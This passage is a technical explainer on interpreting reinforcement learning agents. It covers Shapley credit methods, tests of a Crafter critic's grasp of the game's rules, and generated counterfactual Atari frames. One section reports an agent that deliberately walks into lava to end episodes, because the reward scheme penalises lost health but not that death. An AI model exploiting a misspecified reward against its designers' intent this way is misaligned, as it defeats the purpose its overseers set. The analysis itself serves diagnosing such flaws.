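Nearly all of these chess results describe Stockfish, which is not a reinforcement learning agent. Its evaluation network learned by supervised training on positions already labeled with scores or results, and a search program then looks many moves ahead. Tang and colleagues used version 17, and Spinnato used 17.1. In one position, Spinnato also tried Leela Chess Zero, which learned through self-play in the manner of AlphaZero. Both engines evaluated the position as better for White, but Stockfish gave an advanced white rook much more credit than the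 black queen, while Leela gave the two about equal credit. The credits therefore depend on the evaluator as well as the position. A researcher could replace the engine with a trained critic, but these studies don't show how sensible its credits would be.

### Choices, results and predictions

A researcher explaining a reinforcement learning agent also has to choose which quantity to divide up. SVERL, a framework by Beechey and colleagues, computes separate Shapley values for the agent's behaviour (the probability that it takes a given action), its performance (the return it actually gets), and value estimation (the return that it or an observer predicts).

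The features in SVERL are entries in the agent's observation, such as a coordinate or the contents of a square. A coordinate can't be taken off the board like a knight, so SVERL treats it as unknown. To find the value estimate when only some features are known, it averages the estimates for all the states the agent visits that share those features, weighted by how often they occur:

$$\hat v_s(C)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat v(S)\mid S_C=s_C\bigr]$$

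Here *C* is the set of known features, *s*_C is their values in the state being explained, and *S* is a state the agent might visit. Averaging the action probabilities in the same way gives the behaviour. Performance is the return the agent gets when it acts on these averaged probabilities whenever it is in the state being explained and has full information in every other state.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that follows two road signs. The first points right and gives the distance as 10 miles, and the second points left and gives it as 2 miles. The car turns right, then left, and arrives. It loses 1 point for each turn and earns 10 for arriving, so the first junction is worth 8 points and the second 9. Turning left at the first junction would have been just as quick.

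| What is divided | Sign unknown | Sign known | Credit to direction | Credit to distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First junction: chance of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First junction: return obtained | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| First junction: value estimate | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second junction: chance of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second junction: return obtained | 4 | 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
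| Second junction: value estimate | 8.5 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect its return, because both routes are equally long. The sign still lowers the value estimate because it shows that the car is at the junction farther from its destination. Without the sign, the best estimate is 8.5, the average of the two junctions' values.

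A feature can also affect the return without affecting the estimate. In tic-tac-toe, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws. Every state it visits therefore has the same value, so no square gets credit for the estimate. But when the opponent has two marks in a row, those marks get credit for performance, because an agent that didn't know about them might lose by failing to block. Anyone who looked only at the value credits would conclude that the threat was irrelevant.

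The credits can have opposite signs. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent guesses a two-letter code made of As and Bs. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place. This clue improves its return by helping it choose its next guess, but lowers the value estimate because a clue of zero would have revealed the code as BB.

Averaging a feature's credits for behaviour or value estimation over a whole game does not show how important the feature is overall. Beechey and colleagues prove that this average is always 0 when each state is weighted by how often the agent visits it. The credits measure departures from the agent's own average, and these cancel out, as the value credits of −0.25 and 0.25 do in the road-sign table.

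SVERL's exact calculations soon become impractical as games get larger. Beechey and colleagues completed them for a 4×4 Minesweeper board, which has 16 features and about 175,000 states. The Generals.io agent's board input contains 21,888 numbers, so a researcher would have to group them into armies, castles or regions before dividing the value estimate among those groups.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) reduces the computation by training networks to estimate the credits. One network receives states with some features hidden at random and learns to predict what the agent's policy or critic outputs for the full state. It can't tell apart states that differ only in the hidden features, so its error is smallest when it predicts the average output for those states, which is the quantity SVERL needs. Another network then learns to output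 the Shapley values.

In a version of Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, the mean squared errors fell below 0.01. The largest version had 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training converged reliably there too, but exact values are infeasible to compute at that size, so a low training error shows only that the second network's outputs closely match the first's. In one position from this game, the rows the agent had not yet used were correctly given contributions close to zero.

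### Why one action rather than another

None of these credits directly explains why an agent prefers one move to another, since a feature can raise the values of both equally. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, therefore divide up the gap between the best action *a*\* and an alternative *a*:

$$Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,a)$$

They also use a version that compares the values of the states the two actions lead to. In the top-left corner of a small grid where moving right is always best, the agent's row gets a credit of 3.2 and its column 7.8 for moving right. For moving up into the wall, the credits are 3.2 and 5.8. Moving right is better by 2, and all of that comes from the column. The row's credit is large but the same for both moves, so it doesn't help explain the choice.

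Comparing the values of the next states can favour the wrong move when a move earns an immediate reward. In the corridor with the coin, picking up the coin leads to a state worth 0, while stepping away leads to a state with a positive value, so the comparison would favour stepping away. The difference between Q-values avoids this problem because Q includes the reward for the move itself.

A bigger problem is that Shi and colleagues handle missing features by training a new policy on each subset of features. Their credits therefore measure how useful a feature is to agents that learn with or without it, not how the original agent uses it. An agent trained without the enemy's position in Pong would probably learn to watch the ball, so the enemy would get little credit, even if the original agent depended completely on the enemy's position. Beechey and colleagues avoid retraining because a policy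 that learns from partial information may not resemble the one they want to explain.

### Positions that could never arise

The main objection to all these methods is that they rely on situations the game would never produce. A chess player can't lose six chosen pieces while everything else stays where it is. If an evaluator's output for such a board means little, an average over thousands of them may mean little too, even though the credits add up exactly.

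For a chess engine, one can reply that the altered board is still a chess position. Stockfish can use the rules to search through the moves that follow, even if no real game could have led there. This reply is much weaker for a critic that evaluates the board in a single pass, because its estimate depends entirely on its training, which may have included nothing like a board with two kings, a queen and eight untouched pawns.

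SVERL averages only over states that the agent visits. This removes the impossible states, but it gives a feature credit for what it reveals about the agent's action, whether or not the policy uses that feature. In the road-sign example, Beechey and colleagues specify that the car follows the arrows and ignores the distances. Yet the distance gets half the credit for the car's behaviour, because "10 miles" always appears with "right" on the signs the car meets. In Pong, the enemy's paddle and the ball are almost always at the same height, so this method would give them similar credit whichever one the agent was following.

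The alternative fills in the unknown features with values from other visited states, regardless of the known features. For the car, this would produce a nonexistent sign that points right and says 2 miles. The car would still turn right because its policy ignores the distance. The direction would get the full credit of 0.5 and the distance would get 0, which correctly describes what the policy uses. Beechey and colleagues prefer to average over real states because a policy's response to an impossible one may be undefined or meaningless. They accept that the choice may depend on the user, who has to know which assumption was used to calculate the credits.

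Averaging over real states is also difficult in a large game. Most positions in the middle of a chess game occur only once, so after fixing the squares of a few pieces, a researcher may find no other recorded position to average over. Beechey and Şimşek estimate such averages with a network, but they point out that stored experience covers only a small part of the possible states in such settings.

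A researcher with enough compute could calculate the credits both ways, once averaging over only real states and once varying the features independently. If a feature gets credit only from the first calculation, the agent's estimate probably doesn't depend on it, and the credit comes from something else that varies with it. If the feature gets credit from both, the researcher can then change it in a state where the game allows the change and check whether the estimate moves as the credits suggest.

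## Has the value function learned the rules of the game?

In Crafter, an agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. To make one, it needs wood, coal and iron, and it must be near a table and a furnace. Building the furnace takes stone, which the agent can mine only with a simpler pickaxe. Nobody tells the agent these rules, but it can't get the reward for a diamond without the iron pickaxe, so a critic that learned only to predict reward might still produce estimates that fit the rules.

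Naderi and colleagues tested this by editing recorded observations and checking whether the critic's estimates followed the order that the rules imply. They conclude that the critic contains an implicit "world model" of Crafter. Their results are good evidence for part of that claim. The main weakness is that the order of the estimates can rule out only some of the other explanations.

### The agent and the recordings

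The agent played Craftax-Classic. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Craftax*, introduced this version as a rewrite of Crafter that runs up to 250 times faster, with small differences in how it generates worlds and how many creatures can exist at once. The agent's input is a list of 1,345 numbers instead of a picture. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) breaks the list down:

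| Numbers | What they hold |
|---|---|
| 1,323 | The 7×9 cells around the agent, with 17 numbers per cell for the type of block and 4 for creatures |
| 12 | The inventory: materials, saplings and tools |
| 4 | Health, food, drink and energy |
| 4 | The direction the agent faces |
| 2 | The light level, and whether the agent is asleep |

The list doesn't include the achievements the agent has already unlocked, and the agent has no record of earlier steps in the episode. Its inventory is therefore its best indication of how far it has progressed, and this affects several of the results.

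Naderi and colleagues trained the agent using PPO with a discount factor of 0.99. It played 1,024 copies of the game at once, and the network was updated after every 64 steps in each copy. Training continued for 100 billion steps, but they report using the version saved at 10 billion for most of the tests, including all those on pickaxes, plants, water and food. A person playing at five steps a second, roughly the speed at which Matthews and colleagues play, would need about 63 years to take 10 billion steps.

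The researchers then recorded 10,000 episodes. For each test, they selected states that fit a description, copied each state's observation, changed a few of its numbers and ran the critic on every version. A state passed if the estimates were in the expected order. The researchers never continued play from an edited state, so the pass rates describe the critic and not what the agent would have done.

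| Test | Expected ordering | States | Passed | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory swap | The early inventory gives the higher value in both an early and a late scene | 10,000 pairs | 89.06% | 25% |
| Diamond and iron pickaxe | Having both gives the highest of four values | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe | Having both gives the highest of four values | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
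| Ripe plant | A ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |
| Water | Water adds most value when health and drink are both low | 9,473 | 82.25% | 29% |
| Cow | A cow adds most value when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83.24% | 29% |

The last column matters when comparing rows. The plant test has the highest pass rate, but random guessing would pass it half the time.

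### Pickaxes and plants

For the diamond test, the researchers took the state just before the agent collected its first diamond, in each of the 3,504 episodes where it collected one. In these states, the agent was awake, facing the diamond and carrying an iron pickaxe. The researchers left out 21 states in which it also carried enough material to make another pickaxe. They made four versions of each remaining state by keeping or deleting the pickaxe, and by keeping the visible diamonds or turning them all into stone. The version with both the pickaxe and the diamonds had the highest value in 95.61% of cases.

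The iron test works the same way but uses a stone pickaxe instead of an iron one. A stone pickaxe needs only wood and stone, so the researchers had to leave out far more states, 3,281 of 9,848. The pass rate was 87.67%. The paper's conclusion mentions coal and the stone pickaxe, but this test concerns iron. The two pass rates come from different groups of states, so we can't conclude from the gap that the critic has learned one rule better than the other. Deleting a tool also makes the agent appear to be at an earlier stage of the game, with more reward ahead. That would raise the estimate and work against the ordering, perhaps more strongly for a tool that the agent makes early.

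In the plant test, the researchers made only one edit in each of 1,883 episodes. When the agent was about to eat its first ripe plant, they changed that plant to an unripe one. The value estimate fell in 99.31% of cases, by 0.652 on average.

Eating the ripe plant earns 1 immediately, so the estimate should fall by 1 if the agent will never eat the unripe plant, and by less if it will wait for the plant to ripen. With a discount factor of 0.99, the fall of 0.652 would be right for an agent that eats the plant about 105 steps later, because 0.99¹⁰⁵ is about 0.348. It would also fit a critic that responds to ripeness but underestimates the reward. Rollouts from the edited states could distinguish between these explanations. Checking only that the estimate is higher for the ripe plant can't, since a fall of 0.01 would also pass that test.

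### The inventory as a measure of progress

In the inventory swap, the researchers took one state 20% of the way through each episode and another 80% of the way through. They swapped the 12 inventory numbers between the two states and left everything else, including the surroundings and health, unchanged. In 89.06% of episodes, the critic valued the early inventory above the late one in both scenes. The two inventories were identical in 100 episodes, so the critic could not value one above the other. Without those episodes, the rate is 89.96%.

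A richer inventory lowers the value estimate because Crafter rewards each achievement only once per episode. An agent with an iron pickaxe has normally already collected the rewards for wood, stone, coal, iron and several tools, so fewer remain to be earned.

This pattern holds in ordinary play but is not a rule of the game. Suppose a researcher puts an iron pickaxe in the inventory of an agent that has just started. The agent can still earn a reward for every achievement, and the diamond is now much easier to get, so a player who knew the rules would consider the new position better. The critic's estimate would probably fall. The lower estimate might even be correct for this agent, because the policy receives the same edited inventory and could skip the easy achievements as though it had already done them. Only rollouts would show whether it does.

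Naderi and colleagues call the inventory effect a heuristic and warn that it can distort estimates when something else in the state matters more. They consider the method useful for finding such dependencies in safety audits, because an agent that puts too much weight on one feature may misjudge situations where that feature is misleading.

In their clearest example, an agent needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, so a critic that followed the diamond pattern would value stone plus a pickaxe above stone alone. The actual critic usually values stone alone more highly. Naderi and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method, because stone is so common that a well-targeted edit is hard to design, and the inventory effect outweighs the rest. That is plausible, but the result also counts against the claim that the critic's estimates follow the rules. If researchers blame every failed ordering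 on a badly designed edit and count only the rest, the critic will look better than it is.

### What a correct ordering can hide

The diamond rule is conditional: the pickaxe makes the diamond worth something. To show that a critic has picked up this condition, a test has to detect an interaction between the diamond and the pickaxe:

$$I=V(\text{both})-V(\text{diamond})-V(\text{pickaxe})+V(\text{neither})$$

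Here are two invented critics that both pass the ordering:

| State | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Pickaxe only | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Diamond only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0.5 |

Critic A adds 0.3 for a diamond and 0.1 for an iron pickaxe, whether or not the other is present. Its estimates don't reflect the rule that connects the two items, but having both still gives the highest value, as it would for any critic that adds value for each item separately. So if all 3,330 passing states had come from a critic like A, the pass rate would still be 95.61%.

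The inventory effect makes this explanation less likely. If an iron pickaxe on its own lowers the estimate because it indicates progress, as in critic B, then a critic that passes the test must have a positive interaction between the pickaxe and the diamond. A fixed bonus for the pickaxe can't both lower the value when there is no diamond and raise it when there is one. This argument is indirect, however, because the swap changed all 12 inventory numbers together and so doesn't isolate the effect of the iron pickaxe, and the stone example concerns a wooden pickaxe.

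The direct check would need no new experiment because the researchers already have four estimates for each of the 3,483 states. They could calculate *I* for every state and report how often it is positive and how large it is. The size matters because a diamond is worth about 1 if the agent can collect it on the next step, and much less if the agent has neither a pickaxe nor the materials for one. An average interaction of 0.5 would fit the rule far better than one of 0.01.

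### Water, food and health

Naderi and colleagues did measure interactions in the tests on water and food. They chose states five steps before the agent drank or ate a cow, with the water or cow in view. They made eight versions of each state by setting health to 2 or 9 (the maximum), setting the drink or food level to 0 or 9, and keeping or removing the water or cow. They replaced any water they removed with grass.

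The quantity of interest is how much the resource adds to the estimate at a given health *h* and drink or food level *r*:

$$\Delta(h,r)=V(h,r,\text{resource present})-V(h,r,\text{resource missing})$$

| Comparison | Water | Cow |
|---|---|---|
| The resource helps an agent with low health and an empty level: Δ(2,0) > 0 | 94.46% | 99.49% |
| It helps more when the level is empty than when it is full: Δ(2,0) > Δ(2,9) | 98.47% | 99.82% |
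| It helps more when health is low than when it is full: Δ(2,0) > Δ(9,0) | 85.63% | 83.53% |
| All of these at once | 82.25% | 83.24% |

Unrelated random numbers would give about 29% in the last row, which is the chance that the first of three random differences is both positive and the largest.

The second row is the best evidence in the study that the critic combines facts the way the game does. A critic that gave water a fixed bonus would have the same Δ at every drink level, so it couldn't pass. This critic gave water a larger advantage for a thirsty agent in over 98% of states, compared with 50% by chance. The main pass rates of 82% and 83% depend on harder comparisons than the diamond result, which looks more impressive.

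The third row, on health, is weaker, and it is harder to interpret because either of two reasons would produce the ordering. An agent at health 2 that finds water can survive to earn more achievements, and it can also collect a reward of 0.1 for each health point it recovers, up to 0.7 in total before discounting. An agent at full health has no health to recover.

The paper goes a step further and reports positive three-way interactions, meaning that thirst increases the value of water more when health is low:

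$$[\Delta(2,0)-\Delta(2,9)]-[\Delta(9,0)-\Delta(9,9)]>0$$

The paper's table of results has no row for the three-way interaction, and the comparisons above don't establish that there is one. Suppose Δ is 0.5 at low health with no drink, 0.2 at low health with full drink, 0.4 at full health with no drink and 0.1 at full health with full drink. Every comparison in the table comes out as expected, but thirst adds 0.3 to Δ at both levels of health, so the three-way interaction is 0. The researchers' eight estimates per state are enough to calculate the interaction, and a distribution of the results would be useful because a dependence on three facts together is harder to explain by a simple association.

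Some of the eight versions may also be unusual observations. An agent with no drink left soon loses health, so full health and an empty drink level rarely occur together for long. As with the artificial changes to Atari screens, the critic's output for a rare combination is weaker evidence than its output for a common one.

### States one step from the reward

The diamond, iron and plant tests all use states in which the agent was about to succeed. In the diamond test, it had already found the diamond, walked up to it and turned to face it. In training, such states led to a reward of 1 on the next step, which is about the easiest thing for a critic to learn. Naderi and colleagues acknowledge that the diamond test covers diamonds the agent can collect immediately, not distant ones.

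A value function that is accurate in one setting may not be accurate in another. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) tested a critic in a different setting, where an agent proposes several actions and the critic rates the state each one leads to. At randomly chosen states, the critic put only 57% of 195 pairs of actions in the right order. Its accuracy was 53% in the half of the pairs where its two estimates were closest and 71% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. The right order was itself estimated from only three continuations per action, so some of the apparent errors are probably noise. Still, a diamond right in front of the agent should produce one of the largest gaps between estimates in the game.

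Choosing only successful episodes also leaves out the most interesting failures. The agent collected a diamond in about 35% of the recorded episodes. In some of the others, it may have stood near a diamond with an iron pickaxe and walked away. If the critic also passed the ordering test in those episodes, the policy would more likely be at fault. If the critic failed, the 95.61% would overstate what it had learned.

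The agent can mine stone, so stone is not a neutral replacement for a diamond or a piece of iron. Even without the iron pickaxe, the agent usually has simpler pickaxes that work on stone, so the edit swaps one usable resource for another. Replacing the diamond with grass or bare path would introduce other differences, because the agent can walk on those, but if the ordering stayed the same across several replacements, the choice of stone would matter less. The edit also removes every diamond in view, not only the one in front of the agent.

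A larger gap is that all the results come from one training run. The 95% confidence interval for the diamond test, 94.92% to 96.27%, covers variation between samples of episodes from the same agent, but not variation between agents. Training with another random seed might produce a critic with a weaker inventory effect or a stronger response to pickaxes.

Matthews and colleagues trained ten agents from different seeds on Craftax-Classic, for a billion steps each. Those agents had a memory but, like the tested agent, collected diamonds only some of the time and very rarely ate plants. The tested agent's uneven skills are therefore not peculiar to its seed, although these results provide no evidence about its critic.

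### When the agent could have learned each ordering

The agent's success rates during training put rough limits on when the orderings could have appeared, because a critic can't learn that diamonds bring reward until the agent has collected some:

| Achievement | 10 million steps | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect iron | 0.9% | 76.5% | 93.4% | 98.3% | 100% |
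| Make iron pickaxe | 0% | 35.3% | 74.4% | 96.6% | 94.4% |
| Collect diamond | 0% | 0.7% | 14.9% | 30.5% | 41.7% |
| Eat plant | 0% | 0% | 3.3% | 20.3% | 52.8% |

On this evidence, the critic had some data from which to learn the iron ordering starting somewhere between 10 and 100 million steps. Before 100 million steps, it would have had very little data for the diamond ordering and even less for the plant ordering. A diamond ordering that appeared at 10 million steps would be a warning sign, since the critic could hardly have learned it from diamonds.

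These success rates are rough. Every figure in the 10-billion column is a multiple of 1/59, and every figure in the last column a multiple of 1/36, so they apparently come from only 59 and 36 episodes. The fall in the iron pickaxe rate from 96.6% to 94.4% is well within sampling noise.

After 10 billion steps, the agent ate a plant in only about a fifth of its episodes, yet the critic's estimate fell almost every time a ripe plant became unripe. The critic can evidently learn what a ripe plant is worth long before the policy reliably gets one. Getting one is hard mostly because of the wait. A sapling takes many hundreds of steps to become edible, according to *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021), which introduced Crafter.

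### In what sense is this a world model?

PPO is model-free, meaning it never trains a network to predict the game's next state. Naderi and colleagues ask whether such an algorithm learns a model of the game anyway. The answer depends on how broadly "model" is defined.

Some agents have a separate world model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) trains a network that starts from a real observation and, together with the policy, generates imagined sequences of states, actions and rewards, with a flag at each step for whether the episode continues. The critic is a different network, which learns from those sequences. A researcher can compare the imagined future with the real one and see where they differ.

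MuZero, which learned chess and Go, uses a model that learns to predict future values instead of complete future states, so it can leave out anything that doesn't affect those values. *Visualizing MuZero Models* found that the internal states it predicts for a sequence of actions can diverge from its encoding of the observations that actually follow. Even a system that looks ahead evidently doesn't need an accurate copy of the game to predict value well.

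A PPO critic does less than either of these. It turns one observation into one number and doesn't take an action as input, so a researcher can't run it forward to see what it predicts after a move to the left. The Crafter critic could have a world model only in the weaker sense that its estimates change with the facts of the game roughly as they should under the rules. The water and food results support that reading well, and the diamond result supports it if the interaction exists.

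Even so, a large set of learned associations could produce the same value estimates. For example, a critic could learn to predict a reward soon when the agent faces a diamond and has an iron pickaxe, without representing why the pickaxe matters or where pickaxes come from. To distinguish such associations from knowledge of the rules, a test has to involve more than one step of the rules.

The states that Naderi and colleagues excluded would suit this purpose. In 3,281 of the iron states, the agent carried enough wood and stone to make a new stone pickaxe. If it was also near a table, it could replace a lost pickaxe in a step or two, so the estimate should barely fall. If it had no materials, it would have to gather them, so the estimate should fall further. A critic whose output reflected the crafting rules would show this difference, whereas one that had only linked iron and pickaxes with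 reward would respond to the missing pickaxe the same way in both cases. The researchers had good reason to exclude these states from a simple ordering, because the expected answer is less clear-cut, but comparing the two groups would be a better test of whether the critic's output reflects the rules than using either group alone.

Another test is to change the diamond's distance from the agent. Moving it from one step away to five should lower its contribution by about 4%, and putting it behind water should lower the contribution further, since the agent would have to build a path across or go around. These changes would be hard to explain if the value function had learned only that a diamond and a pickaxe appear together.

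### Why so many episodes end in lava

The critic's estimates tend to fall over an episode as the inventory fills up, and the timing of the rewards explains why they fall so steeply. Park, Cho and Ahn (2025), in *CrafterDojo*, trained agents in the same version of the game and measured how many steps each item typically took: 9 for wood, 32 for stone, 111 for iron and 712 for a diamond. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 111 steps away is multiplied by 0.33 and one 712 steps away by less than 0.001. The value at the start of an episode therefore comes almost entirely from the easy, early achievements. Once the agent has those, the remaining ones are usually so far off that discounting reduces their value to almost nothing.

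What remains is the reward for health, which is +0.1 for each point gained and −0.1 for each point lost. This looks balanced, but the loss comes first. If an agent loses a point now and recovers it ten steps later, the discounted total is −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01. For a whole future with no achievements in reach, the sum simplifies to

$$V=0.1\,(\bar h-h_0),\qquad \bar h=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}h_{t+1}$$

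where *h*₀ is the agent's health now and *h̄* is its average future health, with nearer steps counting for more. An agent at full health can't do better than stay there, so its value is at most 0. If it expects its average health to be 8.5 out of 9, its value is −0.05.

Walking into lava ends the episode at once. Naderi and colleagues report that it carries no negative reward, unlike starvation or combat, which first use up the agent's health. Lava is therefore worth 0, which is better than −0.05. In many cases, their agent walked into the lava.

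They explain that an agent should do this once it has collected all the reward in a world where reward is finite. But lava can be the better choice even when the agent still has rewards to collect. The agent found a diamond in only about 35% of the recorded episodes, so most episodes ended with at least one achievement missing. Discounting makes distant achievements count for little. An achievement 500 steps away adds less than 0.007 to the value even if the agent is certain to reach it, which is less than the value it loses by being down one health point for ten steps.

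Some of these deaths may be accidents, because lava lies in the same mountains as the ores. The formula suggests a way to separate them. An agent with 4 health points has up to 0.5 to gain from recovery, so it should stay out of the lava at least until it has recovered. If the reward is responsible, deliberate entries should cluster at or near full health, and the policy should give the final step a high probability. (It is the policy that takes that step, but PPO trains it on the same rewards as the critic.)

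The incentive also depends on whether falling into lava removes the agent's health. Hafner lists lava among the ways an agent's health can reach 0, and says Crafter needs no separate penalty for dying because it already penalises lost health. If lava did remove all the agent's health, entering it at full health would carry a penalty of 0.9. By the formula above, that would be the worst possible outcome, because average future health can't be lower than 0. Matthews and colleagues don't mention lava among the differences they describe between their rewrite and the original. Yet without that health penalty, the same rewards favour ending the episode early.

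Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that, for an agent that maximises reward, death is equivalent to receiving 0 reward forever. An ideal agent that knows how its environment works will therefore avoid certain death if all rewards are at least 0, and choose it if all rewards are negative. Adding a constant to every reward can change which it does. In Crafter, an extra 0.001 for each step alive would add up to 0.1 in total, enough to turn the −0.05 above into +0.05.

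Designers sometimes use this effect on purpose. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) restricts an agent to negative rewards in a landing task, because episodes in that task usually end in success and the agent should get there quickly. In Crafter, the same pressure to end the episode works against the designer's aim.

To counter it, Naderi and colleagues trained a second agent that lost an extra 2 for any death, including death in lava, but not for reaching the time limit. This reverses the comparison between entering lava and carrying on. Lava now brings the penalty of 2 immediately, whereas carrying on delays the penalty, so it is discounted. Even in the worst case, where the loss of all health is counted as immediate and death comes 60 steps later, the total is about −0.9 − 2 × 0.99⁶⁰, or −1.99, and surviving longer improves it. Entering lava could still be better for an agent that is about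 to die anyway, but not for a healthy one that has run out of nearby rewards.

The second agent is an imperfect control for the first because their learning rates followed different schedules, which could partly explain a difference between them. The second agent's rate fell steadily to 0 over its 10 billion training steps. The first agent's rate was falling over 100 billion steps, so after 10 billion steps it was still at about 90% of its starting value. Both agents used the same single seed.

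Park and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, with a penalty of 10. Without the penalty, their agent ended episodes early once it could unlock nothing more. Adding it made the agent survive much longer and complete more achievements, because it was still alive when crops ripened and had time to search for diamonds. The 20,000 episodes they recorded from two agents trained with the penalty averaged 7,887 steps, and 13,800 of them reached the limit of 10,000. Their agents had a memory, so these results don't carry over directly to Naderi and colleagues' agent. But they suggest that its low success with plants and diamonds comes partly from the reward for leaving early, and that its critic learned the value of both from episodes that often stopped before the agent could reach them.

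## What would have to be different for the agent to choose another action?

In the Crafter tests, researchers edited a state by hand and measured how the value estimate changed. A search can also run in the opposite direction. The researcher picks an action that the agent did not take, and a program looks for the smallest change to the state that would make the agent take it. If *s* is the original state, *a*′ the other action and *d* a measure of how much two states differ, the program looks for

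$$s'=\arg\min_{x}\;d(s,x)\quad\text{such that the agent takes } a' \text{ in } x$$

The result depends heavily on how *d* measures difference and on which states the program may consider. In the corridor example, the agent is walking right towards a coin three steps away. To make it walk left, the program could move the coin four cells to the left, just behind the agent, or move the agent four cells to the right, just past the coin. Both changes are small and produce scenes that look ordinary, but neither scene could follow from the original, because the coin doesn't move during play and the agent can't pass it without collecting it. In actual play, the agent might turn left after collecting this coin if there were another one to its left, but that state differs from the original in more ways.

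Measuring the difference in pixels also allows adversarial examples, which are images changed too faintly for a person to notice but enough to switch a network's output. The closest image in which the agent acts differently may be one of these, and a person learns nothing about the game from it. A researcher can avoid this by allowing only real frames, but the closest real frame may differ from the original in many ways.

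### Drawing a frame in which the agent acts differently

Methods that explain image classifiers often swap or fill in regions of a picture. Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019) point out in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* that such edits easily break the rules of an Atari game. Their fuller study, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021), describes a program that redraws the whole frame instead.

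The program splits the agent's own network in two. The first part, *A*, turns the recent frames into a list of 256 numbers, *z*. The last layer, π, turns *z* into a probability for each action.

Two new networks learn to redraw frames. An encoder compresses the current frame into 16 numbers, and a generator reconstructs the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. The 16 numbers are enough to redraw the frame, so without a further constraint the generator would not use the probabilities. A third network, the discriminator, therefore learns to predict the action probabilities from the 16 numbers, while the encoder learns to make those predictions as uncertain as possible. This removes information about the action from the encoding, so the generator has to get it from the probabilities, and changing them changes the frame it produces.

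The program still needs a suitable set of probabilities. Setting the desired action to 100% can produce poor pictures, because the agent may never be that certain. The program instead looks for an internal state that the agent might plausibly have. Most lists of 256 numbers don't correspond to anything the agent would compute, so another pair of networks, a Wasserstein autoencoder, learns to compress *z* into 128 numbers and expand it again. Its training keeps similar internal states close together and leaves fewer gaps between them. The search takes place in this compressed space:

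$$z_w^*=\arg\min_{z_w}\left\{\lVert z_w-E_w(A(s))\rVert_2^2+\log\bigl(1-\pi(D_w(z_w),a')\bigr)\right\}$$

*E*_w compresses and *D*_w expands. The first term keeps the new internal state close to the original, and the second falls as the desired action *a*′ becomes more likely. The program then expands the result, computes the action probabilities from it, and passes them to the generator with the original 16 numbers.

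The "smallest" change is therefore the smallest in the agent's internal representation, but it may not be the smallest on the screen. The search also affects the picture only through the action probabilities, which in Space Invaders are six numbers. If two different reasons for moving left produced the same probabilities, the generator would draw the same picture for both. No step checks whether the agent would take the desired action if it saw the finished picture.

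Some of the pictures are easy to interpret. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its cubes, one picture suggests that the agent would hop up and left if the cube to the upper right had already changed colour. In Seaquest, the submarine would turn around and fire if a new enemy appeared on its left. But another Seaquest picture contains two submarines, which never happened in the training data. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* shows a Ms. Pac-Man picture made by this method in which the agent supposedly moves left, although Ms. Pac-Man is missing from the maze.

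Small objects are especially hard to generate, because a generator can reduce its total error more by perfecting the background than by drawing a bullet. Olson and colleagues ignore very small pixel errors so that training focuses on reducing larger ones. Shots in Space Invaders still disappear occasionally, and the same fault could remove the ball in Pong.

### Finding an agent that can't see its own ship

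Two studies tested the generated images on people who were not machine-learning experts. In the first, 30 people played Space Invaders for five minutes and then rated 30 images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97 and generated ones 4.00. Images from a version without the encoder, discriminator and autoencoder averaged 1.93. Olson and colleagues found no significant difference between the real and generated frames, but this is weak evidence that the two look alike, because there were few raters and the gap was almost a full point.

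For the second study, the researchers trained a flawed agent by removing its own ship from its input. After 160 million steps, it scored almost as well as a normal agent. Sixty participants watched a video of each agent, then said which one had a malfunction and which of four kinds of object it could not see. The participants then examined ten explanations for each agent and noted which objects it seemed to pay attention to. After seeing a chart of their own notes, they answered the same questions again.

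Half of them saw generated frames. The others saw real frames in which the agent took a different action, chosen from 25 million recorded frames as the closest to the original in the agent's internal representation.

| Explanation | Identified the flawed agent before | Identified it after | Also named the flaw after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest real frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

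The drop from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant. Someone who guessed both answers would be right 12.5% of the time, so the real frames barely helped people name the flaw. Since both groups had the chart and a second attempt, practice alone is unlikely to explain the improvement with generated frames.

Even 25 million recorded frames often contained no good match. Some of the nearest frames had many more or fewer aliens, and some came from just after the game had reset. One frame for the flawed agent also showed the ship in a new position, which hid the flaw people were looking for.

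The task suited the generated frames well because the ship never moved in those made for the flawed agent. Viewers only had to notice which object always stayed still, a clue that would work even if the agent did not take the desired action in any of the frames. The clue would be less useful for working out what an agent with normal vision is trying to do.

### Translating a frame from one action to another

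*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) addresses that harder problem. It sorts an agent's recorded frames into groups by the action the agent took in each. To find out what would make the agent go right instead of left, a network translates a "left" frame into a "right" frame, much as image-translation software turns a horse into a zebra while leaving the field behind it unchanged.

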